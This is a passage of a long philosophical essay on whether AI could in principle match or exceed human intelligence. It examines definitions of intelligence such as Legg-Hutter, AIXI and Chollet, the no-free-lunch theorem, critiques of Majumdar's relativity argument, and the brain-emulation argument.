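# Whether AI can in principle go from narrow systems to superintelligence

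## The question and what "possible in principle" means

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive domains. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether a machine could have it. The success of recent AI has added a debate about whether systems like today's could lead to it. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "impossible" for very different obstacles.

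Narrow AI performs well, perhaps better than any human, in one domain or a few. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from scratch and came to play it better than people do. In John Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), the philosopher David Chalmers said it surpassed people only in "one very limited dimension of game playing".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a human across nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether one exists yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and the president of OpenAI said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither tied the claim to a definition or a test. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as matching most human experts at most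 intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition.

Examples of superintelligence are imaginary. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, MIT AI researcher Max Tegmark describes a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. But Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, two days after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The computer scientist Yann LeCun answered, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Whether driving counts as a cognitive task is debatable, but LeCun was right to ask about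 breadth, because a system that far surpassed people only in mathematics would still be a narrow AI.

### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing gave the question something like its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" at this game, not how the computers of 1950 would do. Near the end of the paper, he hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A year later he went beyond this hope for equality, writing, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes that remark together with Turing's view that people would feel "greatly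 humbled" even if they kept the power to switch the machines off.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Most people now use the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

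Because Good's definition uses "all" and Bostrom's uses "virtually all", a machine that never surpassed humans at one talent could still meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. At some tasks, humans can already perform as well as possible. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe ends in a draw, for example, so no machine can beat a person who plays perfectly. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, accounts for this by counting a machine as passing in a domain if it either beats all humans by a significant margin or performs as well as possible.

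### Three claims

Anyone who thinks today's AI could lead to superintelligence makes three claims. The match claim is that a machine could equal human intelligence. The exceed claim is that a machine could go far beyond it. The reach claim is that people can build such a machine starting from existing AI.

The reach claim implies the exceed claim, and the exceed claim implies the match claim, but the reverse implications do not hold. According to the theological objection that Turing discussed in 1950, thinking belongs to an immortal soul that God has given to humans but not to machines. Someone who believes this rejects the match claim, and therefore the other two. Another sceptic might accept the match claim but reject the other two, on the grounds that human thought is already close to the best possible and no machine could far surpass it. A third might expect engineers to copy a brain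 into software one day and then improve on it, but regard language models as a dead end. That person accepts the match and exceed claims but rejects the reach claim.

Many statements that sound like denials are consistent with all three claims. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September 2026 that present systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Even if Mitchell is right, the distance that remains does not rule out later systems reaching that level.

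### The vocabulary of computation

Several arguments against the match and reach claims are mathematical, and they use a handful of terms from the theory of computation.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without judgement. Turing pictured a clerk who works from a book of fixed rules, has no authority to deviate from them and never runs out of paper. One algorithm for the square root of 2 starts with a guess of 1.5, divides 2 by the guess, takes the average of the guess and the result as the new guess, and repeats. Two rounds give 1.414216, which is off by about two millionths.

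A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is a minimal version of the clerk. It has an endless tape of squares with one symbol in each, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The current symbol and the machine's internal state determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Nearly all computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. They cannot prove this, since "algorithm" began as an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample. Turing concluded in the 1950 paper that one digital computer, with enough memory and speed and the right program, can mimic any other machine that moves in distinct steps. All digital computers are therefore equivalent except in speed, and in theory it makes no difference whether they run on electricity or on wheels and cards,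 like the engine Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time. The best-known problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this for every program and every input, although the answer is easy to find for many programs.

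A computable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. Suppose one algorithm needs n² steps for a problem of size n, another needs 2ⁿ, and a computer takes a billion steps a second. At n = 100, the first finishes in ten millionths of a second, while the second needs about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every algorithm for it needs a number of steps that grows this rapidly with n.

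NP-hardness is the usual evidence of intractability. Take a salesman who must visit 20 towns and return home within a certain distance. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up 20 distances, but finding one by trial is slow because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most experts think none exists, but nobody has proved this. NP-hardness also concerns exact answers in the worst case, and delivery firms plan good routes every day without always finding the shortest ones.

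### Five readings of "AGI will never happen"

Something is possible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, however much it would cost or however long it would take. A person who says "AGI will never happen" may mean that it is impossible in principle, or may be making a much weaker claim. The sentence can mean at least five things, and different evidence would refute each.

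"Impossible in principle" can mean that the idea itself is contradictory, like the idea of a largest prime number. Engineering has no bearing on this claim, and a coherent description of a machine that meets the definition would refute it. Humans have general intelligence, so the contradiction would have to lie in a machine having it. One such argument is that machines only follow rules and thinking is not rule-following. This argument depends on how it defines "machine" and "thinking", and choosing definitions that make it succeed does not show what a machine will be able to do.

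Someone who says AGI is impossible may instead mean that physics forbids it, as it forbids perpetual motion. They then need to name the law that forbids it, or a process in the brain that no artefact could reproduce. Human brains are evidence against any general ban on intelligent matter, at least for people who accept physicalism, the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes. Someone who rejects physicalism can accept all the facts about the brain and still deny that AGI is possible. Only a working system made of other materials would refute them.

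On the intractable reading, a suitable program exists mathematically, but finding or running it would take more computation than anyone will ever have. An algorithm that does the job with a feasible amount of computation would refute this. So would showing that the supposed proof concerns a harder problem than the one AGI has to solve, such as giving perfect answers when human-quality answers would do. The brain shows that *running* a general intelligence can take little computation, but not how much it takes to find one. Since "in principle" ignores the amount of computation required, an intractable task normally remains possible in principle. However, a computation with 2³⁰⁰ steps has more steps than the observable universe has atoms, and at some point on this scale the mathematical obstacle becomes a physical one.

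Much everyday scepticism is about current methods. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that present systems do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information in long tasks, and reason inconsistently. Hassabis nonetheless expects AGI within a few years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), so pointing out these gaps need not mean doubting that AGI is achievable. Copying a brain would not refute scepticism about current methods. That would take a system of the present kind that passes a test both sides accept, and it is hard to get both sides to accept one. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar environments, but 62.7% when the testers used their neutral software instead of an adapter specific to the provider. The organisers added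 that even a full score would not prove AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

Finally, "superintelligence will never happen" may be a forecast that people could build it but won't. Strictly, only building it would refute "never", but budgets, laws and incentives affect the odds. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban that held everywhere and forever would make the sentence true without showing whether superintelligence is possible.

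An AGI built with today's methods would refute all five readings. Otherwise, evidence about one reading does not apply to the others. Repeated failures by language models support the claim that current methods cannot produce AGI, but not the claim that physics forbids it. People make the opposite mistake just as often, citing the brain to show that no physical law forbids intelligent matter and then talking as if AGI were on its way.

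### Chalmers and Dennett

On March 9, 2019, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett discussed the question "Is Superintelligence Impossible?" at Pioneer Works in Brooklyn. The transcript published by Brockman, the moderator, shows that they agreed on the answer but disagreed about something else.

Chalmers argued that superintelligence is possible in principle. On this view, the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Computers let people explore more of it through machine learning, artificial evolution and eventually AI systems that design their successors. This process might produce systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, though Chalmers did not expect that within fifty years. The argument supports the claim that AI can exceed human intelligence, but the size of the space does not by itself show that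 it contains minds much cleverer than ours. Chalmers relies on the chain of AI designers to find them.

Dennett replied that almost nothing Chalmers had said was wrong. He compared conscious AI to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will build in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be a foolish thing to do. He said of conscious AI: "Possible in principle, absolutely no secret ingredients, but we're not going to see it." He thought it wasn't worth building, because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and people need "smart tools" more than "artificial colleagues". He also put Watson, IBM's question-answering system, at less than one percent of the way to an intelligent conscious AI, and said that nobody knew how to do the rest.

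So Dennett denied that it would happen, while Chalmers affirmed that it could, and they had slightly different machines in mind. Dennett's denial was about conscious, autonomous agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question for the event asking whether a program might be arbitrarily competent without being conscious, and Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness in any interesting sense. For the debate, Chalmers called a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he doubted that this required consciousness. A superintelligence of Chalmers's kind could therefore exist without contradicting Dennett's main prediction.

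Dennett and Chalmers disagreed mainly about incentives. Dennett wanted AI to advise and humans to act. Chalmers doubted that this arrangement would last. He cited Tesla's cars, which at first showed the driver a route and later gained a button that let the car follow it alone, at least on freeways. He expected the same pressure to let AI act in finance, war and science. Events have favoured Chalmers on this point, as companies now offer agents that carry out long tasks, using tools and making decisions as they go. One Useful Thing reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when told to launch a business needing no more than 20 minutes of human attention a month, screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps and compiled the first issues from the public agendas of 201 local governments. Firms have strong reasons to build such agents, so the Atlantic bridge is a poor analogy for them.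 This does not settle Dennett's forecast about consciousness, because an agent can run a newsletter whether or not it is conscious.

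## How the definition of intelligence changes the answer

Whether a machine could match or exceed human intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers about 70 definitions and compares them for common features. Some definitions make it easy to prove that a machine could both match and exceed human intelligence, while others rule out superintelligence whatever a machine can do. The definitions differ mainly over which tasks count and whether intelligence is the ability to do those tasks or to learn them. A few also require understanding or a body.

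### The Legg-Hutter measure

Most of the collected definitions mention an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. They turned this definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

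In their framework, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this scheme, given a suitable choice of reward. The intelligence of an agent is then

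Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent: a rule that says how likely it is to take each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
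- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed universal computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but a test-setter would mark that answer wrong. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight so that agents would do well, on average, by expecting simple patterns.

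Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition that needs an approximation before anyone can use it to test real agents. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. Three tasks are enough to show how the measure behaves. Suppose we compare a program that can only play chess with a simple learner that keeps track of what has worked. The numbers in this example are made up, and the real rules of chess would take far more than 8 bits.

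| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 0.0039. The learner scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.0004, or about 0.325, which is 83 times as much. No agent could score more than 0.379, the sum of the weights. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

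Under this definition, no theorem can rule out the match claim. Any person can be treated as the agent π. Finitely many environments carry nearly all of the total weight, and in each of these, nearly all of the person's reward arrives within some finite number of turns. So someone could in theory write a finite table of what the person would do after each history likely to occur in that time. A machine that followed the table would score almost the same as the person, and a longer table would bring it closer. This is true even if an immaterial soul guides the person's choices, because the score depends only on behaviour. However, the table might be too large to fit in the universe.

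### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weight 2^(−K) as the initial probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which eliminates the hypotheses that the observation contradicts. It then evaluates every possible course of future actions and takes the step with the highest expected total reward. In the toy case, AIXI would initially assign the constant button twice the probability of the alternating one. If a button gave a reward once and then stopped, AIXI would switch to the alternating hypothesis.

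*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI earns the most on average, using those same weights, but not in every environment. AIXI is uncomputable because running it would require knowing K, so no machine can be AIXI. If "superintelligence" meant the best possible score, this would prove superintelligence impossible.

But a machine can beat humans without reaching AIXI's maximum score, since humans don't reach it either. The table argument applies to AIXI as well as to people, because a finite table can imitate AIXI's choices closely enough to get arbitrarily close to its score. People fall short of the maximum on any list of tasks that gives real weight to, say, multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head. So some finite table, and therefore some computable agent, outscores every human. It is therefore mathematically possible for machines to exceed human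 intelligence on the Legg-Hutter definition.

This is weaker than it sounds, partly because the table might be too large to exist. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers have written algorithms that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each equal step in intelligence. It is also unclear how far above humans the maximum lies, and Legg and Hutter leave the question open. Simple environments get most of the weight in the score, and people should do well in them, so the human score could already be a large fraction of the maximum. It could also be low, because the brain is specialised for human senses.

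Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Others make limited resources part of the definition. The AI researcher Pei Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that standard AIXI has no intelligence, because it has unlimited computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions a compromise, Hutter's bounded agent AIXItl, which limits the length of the programs it considers and the time they get on each turn. AIXItl is computable but still extremely impractical.

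### Who chooses the reference machine?

K(μ) depends on the computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a constant. This constant is harmless for predicting a sequence because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows, a different machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes. AIXI, which has to act as well as predict, has no such guarantee.

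In the toy case, changing the reference machine can flip the ranking. Suppose a new machine reads a single 0 as the whole description of chess, and anything that starts with 1 as a program for the old machine. The button games now take 3 and 4 bits, one more each than before, but chess takes only 1 bit, so its weight is a half. The chess program's score rises from 0.0039 to 0.5 and the learner's falls to about 0.21, so the chess program now ranks as more intelligent, though neither agent has changed.

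Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple reference machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. One could require a reference machine that some other machine can simulate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the other machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) only partly answers the question of which machines are natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

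The formula allows a reference machine whose shortest programs describe worlds that reward only behaving exactly like one particular person. That person would then score close to the maximum, and nothing could far surpass them. This would be a silly choice of machine because people care about arithmetic, medicine and planning, not about imitating one person. So the supposedly universal measure needs a judgement about which tasks matter before it can support the claim that machines could greatly exceed humans.

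### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes that judgement openly and measures intelligence against human tasks. He also objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because skill can come from knowledge that engineers build in or from enormous amounts of practice. In the 1970s, many people thought that playing chess required the whole range of rational thought. After Deep Blue won, researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess computer but very little about the mind. Chollet also describes a program that stores a vast number of video-game situations, each with the right move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else.

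So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are how much of a good solution the system contains at the start. Experience is how much relevant new information it takes in while practising. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution is still missing from the simplest program that would have handled the practice cases, even with the system's starting knowledge added.

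Suppose two learners reach the same skill level, 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.4 units of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs 1.0 units and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. Testing their skill only after training would not reveal this difference.

Chollet thinks that machines could match human intelligence in this sense, and sees no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. A machine could exceed it by learning the same things from less experience, or by learning a wider range of things. But his definition separates intelligence from capability. A system that outperformed every expert in every field after a million times as much practice would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but might not be very intelligent by Chollet's. Much of the disagreement over language models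 is similar, since they know more than any person but have also read vastly more. ARC-AGI-3, the test on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended so heavily on the software around the model, descends from a benchmark that Chollet proposed in the same paper.

Chollet did not offer learning efficiency as the only correct definition of intelligence. The sceptical dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) seems right that it is one sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word. For example, a doctor who learned slowly but now diagnoses brilliantly is intelligent in an ordinary sense.

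### Are humans general?

Chollet also denies that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People can find a nearly shortest route around a small map of towns in time roughly proportional to the number of towns. But when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest town next. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and unable to do it in four. On this view, evolution gave people a broad set of abilities suited to their own world.

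In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents his side, arguing that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Hassabis, with support from Elon Musk, said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that "they are in fact extremely general".

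A counting argument supports LeCun. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from 60 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁸, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ such rules. A brain that stored 10¹⁵ bits could tell apart at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of them, a tiny fraction. But with a few more inputs, any computer would also be limited to a tiny fraction of the rules, and nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

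Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong. For any computable learner, a program can run the learner and output the opposite of each prediction, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every term wrong, however much data it sees. A person with enough paper and patience can, however, *carry out* any algorithm, like the clerk Turing imagined. A cheap laptop can too, so in this sense machines matched human generality decades ago.

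I think the two sides disagree more about the word "general" than about minds. Hassabis uses it to describe what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun uses it to describe what a brain does with the resources it has. Neither position is an argument against superintelligence, and LeCun's makes it more plausible. If people are specialists with blind spots, a machine without those blind spots could outperform them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

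The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning intelligence that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. This definition assumes that machines can exceed humans. It also leaves open who decides what is important, the same question that came up with the reference machine.

The Legg-Hutter definition gives every agent a score, including a dog or a thermostat, and the best score is a limit that no machine has to reach. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment, but the definition doesn't require that.

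### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good values of an unknown function f by examining one point at a time and never the same point twice. Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of possible values. For any two such algorithms a and b, any number of steps m, and any sequence d of m observed values,

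Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over every function f from X to Y. In words, if all possible functions count equally, every algorithm is as likely as every other to find any given run of values. No algorithm is better on average than any other, including random search. A similar theorem applies to learning from examples.

For example, three lamps that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns. After someone has seen two of the lamps, two patterns remain, one with the third lamp on and one with it off. If all eight patterns are equally likely, every method of guessing the third lamp is right half the time. But if one switch controls all three lamps, only two patterns can occur. Guessing that the third lamp matches the others is then always right, and guessing the opposite is always wrong.

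The theorem does not rule out general intelligence, because the real world has regularities. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and the same physics holds everywhere. Counting all functions equally means counting mostly noise, because fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits have a description even 10 bits shorter. An algorithm can do better than chance on everything that matters to anyone and worse on the noise, where nothing is at stake. Legg and Hutter made the same reply in 2007, pointing out that their measure does not weight environments equally.

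The no free lunch theorem rules out learning without inductive bias, the built-in preferences that let a learner generalise from limited data. A general machine can have such preferences, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. If it did, it would rule out general humans too, since, as Chollet notes, it covers human intelligence along with every other algorithm.

Goldfeder and colleagues add their own argument that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves none for each. This assumes that tasks do not share skills, but someone who learns to read does not have to learn again for each book.

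### Generality relative to a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, attempts to prove that "this system is an AGI" has no meaning by itself. The paper defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. Whether an agent meets them depends on a family of tasks, a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computation and other resources. Majumdar argues that the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined if the distribution isn't specified.

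That much is sensible, but Majumdar concludes more than the theorems support. To prove that AGI status can change with the task distribution, Majumdar takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, then puts all the probability on one or the other. Each distribution is then a single task, and nobody means that by "general". The proof does not show that an agent's AGI status would differ between two reasonable mixtures of human tasks.

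Another theorem supposedly shows that an "arbitrarily small" shift in the distribution of tasks can make an agent no longer count as AGI. The proof moves probability onto a task that the agent fails. If the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of the time, the proof has to move more than 5%. The shift can be tiny only if the definition allows almost no failure.

Majumdar also claims that no agent can count as an AGI independently of the task distribution. The claim rests on a theorem that an agent's worst average score, over all possible distributions on a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. The theorem is correct, but it supports the opposite conclusion. If an agent scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91 on three tasks and the pass mark is 0.9, it passes under every distribution. Similarly, a machine that greatly exceeded the best humans at each task on a list would be superintelligent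 on that list however anyone weighted the tasks.

The theorem on robustness contains an error. Under the theorem, an agent fails the robustness requirement if a change to the tasks has any chance of making the agent perform noticeably worse. But the requirement allows some failures, so an agent that does badly on 1% of tasks passes if the definition allows 5%. The last step of the proof requires 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the allowed failure rate, which is true only when that rate is zero.

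Majumdar argues that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Someone might still be able to establish the answer for one particular agent. The argument also doesn't apply when the test is a finite list of tasks with time limits, because a tester can run the agent on all of them.

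Asking when AGI will arrive is an ordinary question, though a hard one, once somebody specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the budget. The paper calls predictions of AGI's arrival "category errors", which they would be if forecasters refused to say which tasks they meant.

### Four test cases

A chess engine is superhuman at chess but not generally intelligent by almost any definition. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this is because it earns almost no reward in other environments, at least on a natural reference machine. Chollet's reason is that the engineers supplied the solution. His formula assigns a generalisation difficulty of zero when a system already contains the solution, so the engine scores zero however well it plays.

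Definitions differ more sharply on whether a giant lookup table would be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block used this thought experiment against the Turing test, imagining a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. A table covering all exchanges of just 100 characters, with an alphabet of 30, would need more than 10¹⁴⁷ entries, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be intelligent if it performed well across many environments, because their measure considers only results. Chollet's formula gives it zero, as it does the chess engine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes a table from an algorithm with identical outputs, through a term in the denominator of its formula. Observing the table would not settle the disagreement, because a table indexed by the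 whole conversation would even appear to learn. The choice of definition affects the arguments above, which used tables to show that machines can match and exceed human scores. Someone who denies that tables are intelligent needs a different argument that machines can match human intelligence, such as one based on how the brain works.

A company can design an airliner, which no individual can. Chollet observes that companies and markets fit common definitions of intelligence, such as the ability to pursue goals across many environments, but that people refuse to call them intelligent because they aren't human-like enough. If a large company counts as a single agent, it can assign its best expert to each problem. Given time, it can then do about as well as its best employee at most things, and far better at projects that divide into parts. On a loose reading of Bostrom's definition, superintelligence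 has therefore existed for centuries. This doesn't show whether machines can match people, because the company's intelligence comes from its employees.

A model might prove theorems that no mathematician could prove, yet be unable to run an office. If it scores 1 for mathematics and 0.01 for office work, its ordinary mean is about 0.5, which hides the imbalance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. With equal weights, this is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which gives 0.1. On Bostrom's definition the model is narrow, however deep its theorems are. On the SAI definition, its present incompetence would matter little if it could learn office work quickly and then surpass the staff, but it would fail if it could never learn the work.

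### Bars that settle the matter in advance

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use AGI to mean a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as better than humans.

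A machine could therefore greatly exceed the best individual in nearly every field, and so meet Bostrom's definition, while losing to an organisation of 20,000 specialists. Genewein and colleagues would not call such a machine an ASI. They concede that a system only as good as the experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

A definition of superintelligence can also be so demanding that no machine could meet it. If superintelligence means solving every well-defined problem, it is impossible because no machine can solve the halting problem. If it means perfect play in every computable world, it is impossible because AIXI is uncomputable. Even beating people at everything is impossible, since a person can always force a draw at tic-tac-toe. These proofs are valid, but they don't rule out AI that exceeds human intelligence,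 because humans can't solve the halting problem either. Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It could not signal faster than light, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments it could not simulate.

If far exceeding the best humans in one domain is enough, superintelligence already exists, because a pocket calculator does so at arithmetic. Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived was true if one great feat of mathematics qualifies. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to outperform humans in "virtually all domains", so a machine can meet it without being perfect, but not by excelling in only one domain.

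## The argument that a machine could match the human mind

The usual argument that a machine could match human intelligence is about the brain, so it can persuade even people who deny that a giant lookup table is intelligent. It has three premises:

1. Human intelligence exists.
2. A physical system, the human brain in its body, produces it.
3. Whatever one physical system does, people could in principle build another to do.

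It follows that people could in principle build something with human intelligence. Nobody disputes that human intelligence exists, and physicalists already accept that a physical system produces it. Most of the dispute is about whether people could build another such system, and the answer depends a lot on what counts as a machine. A laboratory that assembled a living brain cell by cell would have built a system that thinks, but few people would call it AI. If "machine" means a digital computer, anyone making the argument also has to show that a computer can do whatever makes brains intelligent.

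In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives two versions of the argument, one about copying the brain and one about repeating what evolution did. From each he concludes that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. Someone who rejects this timetable can still accept that such a machine could exist.

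### Copying the brain

The emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and biology gives little reason to treat the brain differently. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. An exact match is unrealistic because brains are noisy and small errors in a simulation grow. Weather models similarly cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds six weeks from now, but they can produce realistic weather for as long as they run. An emulated lawyer would have to argue cases as well as the original, but would not have to choose the same words.

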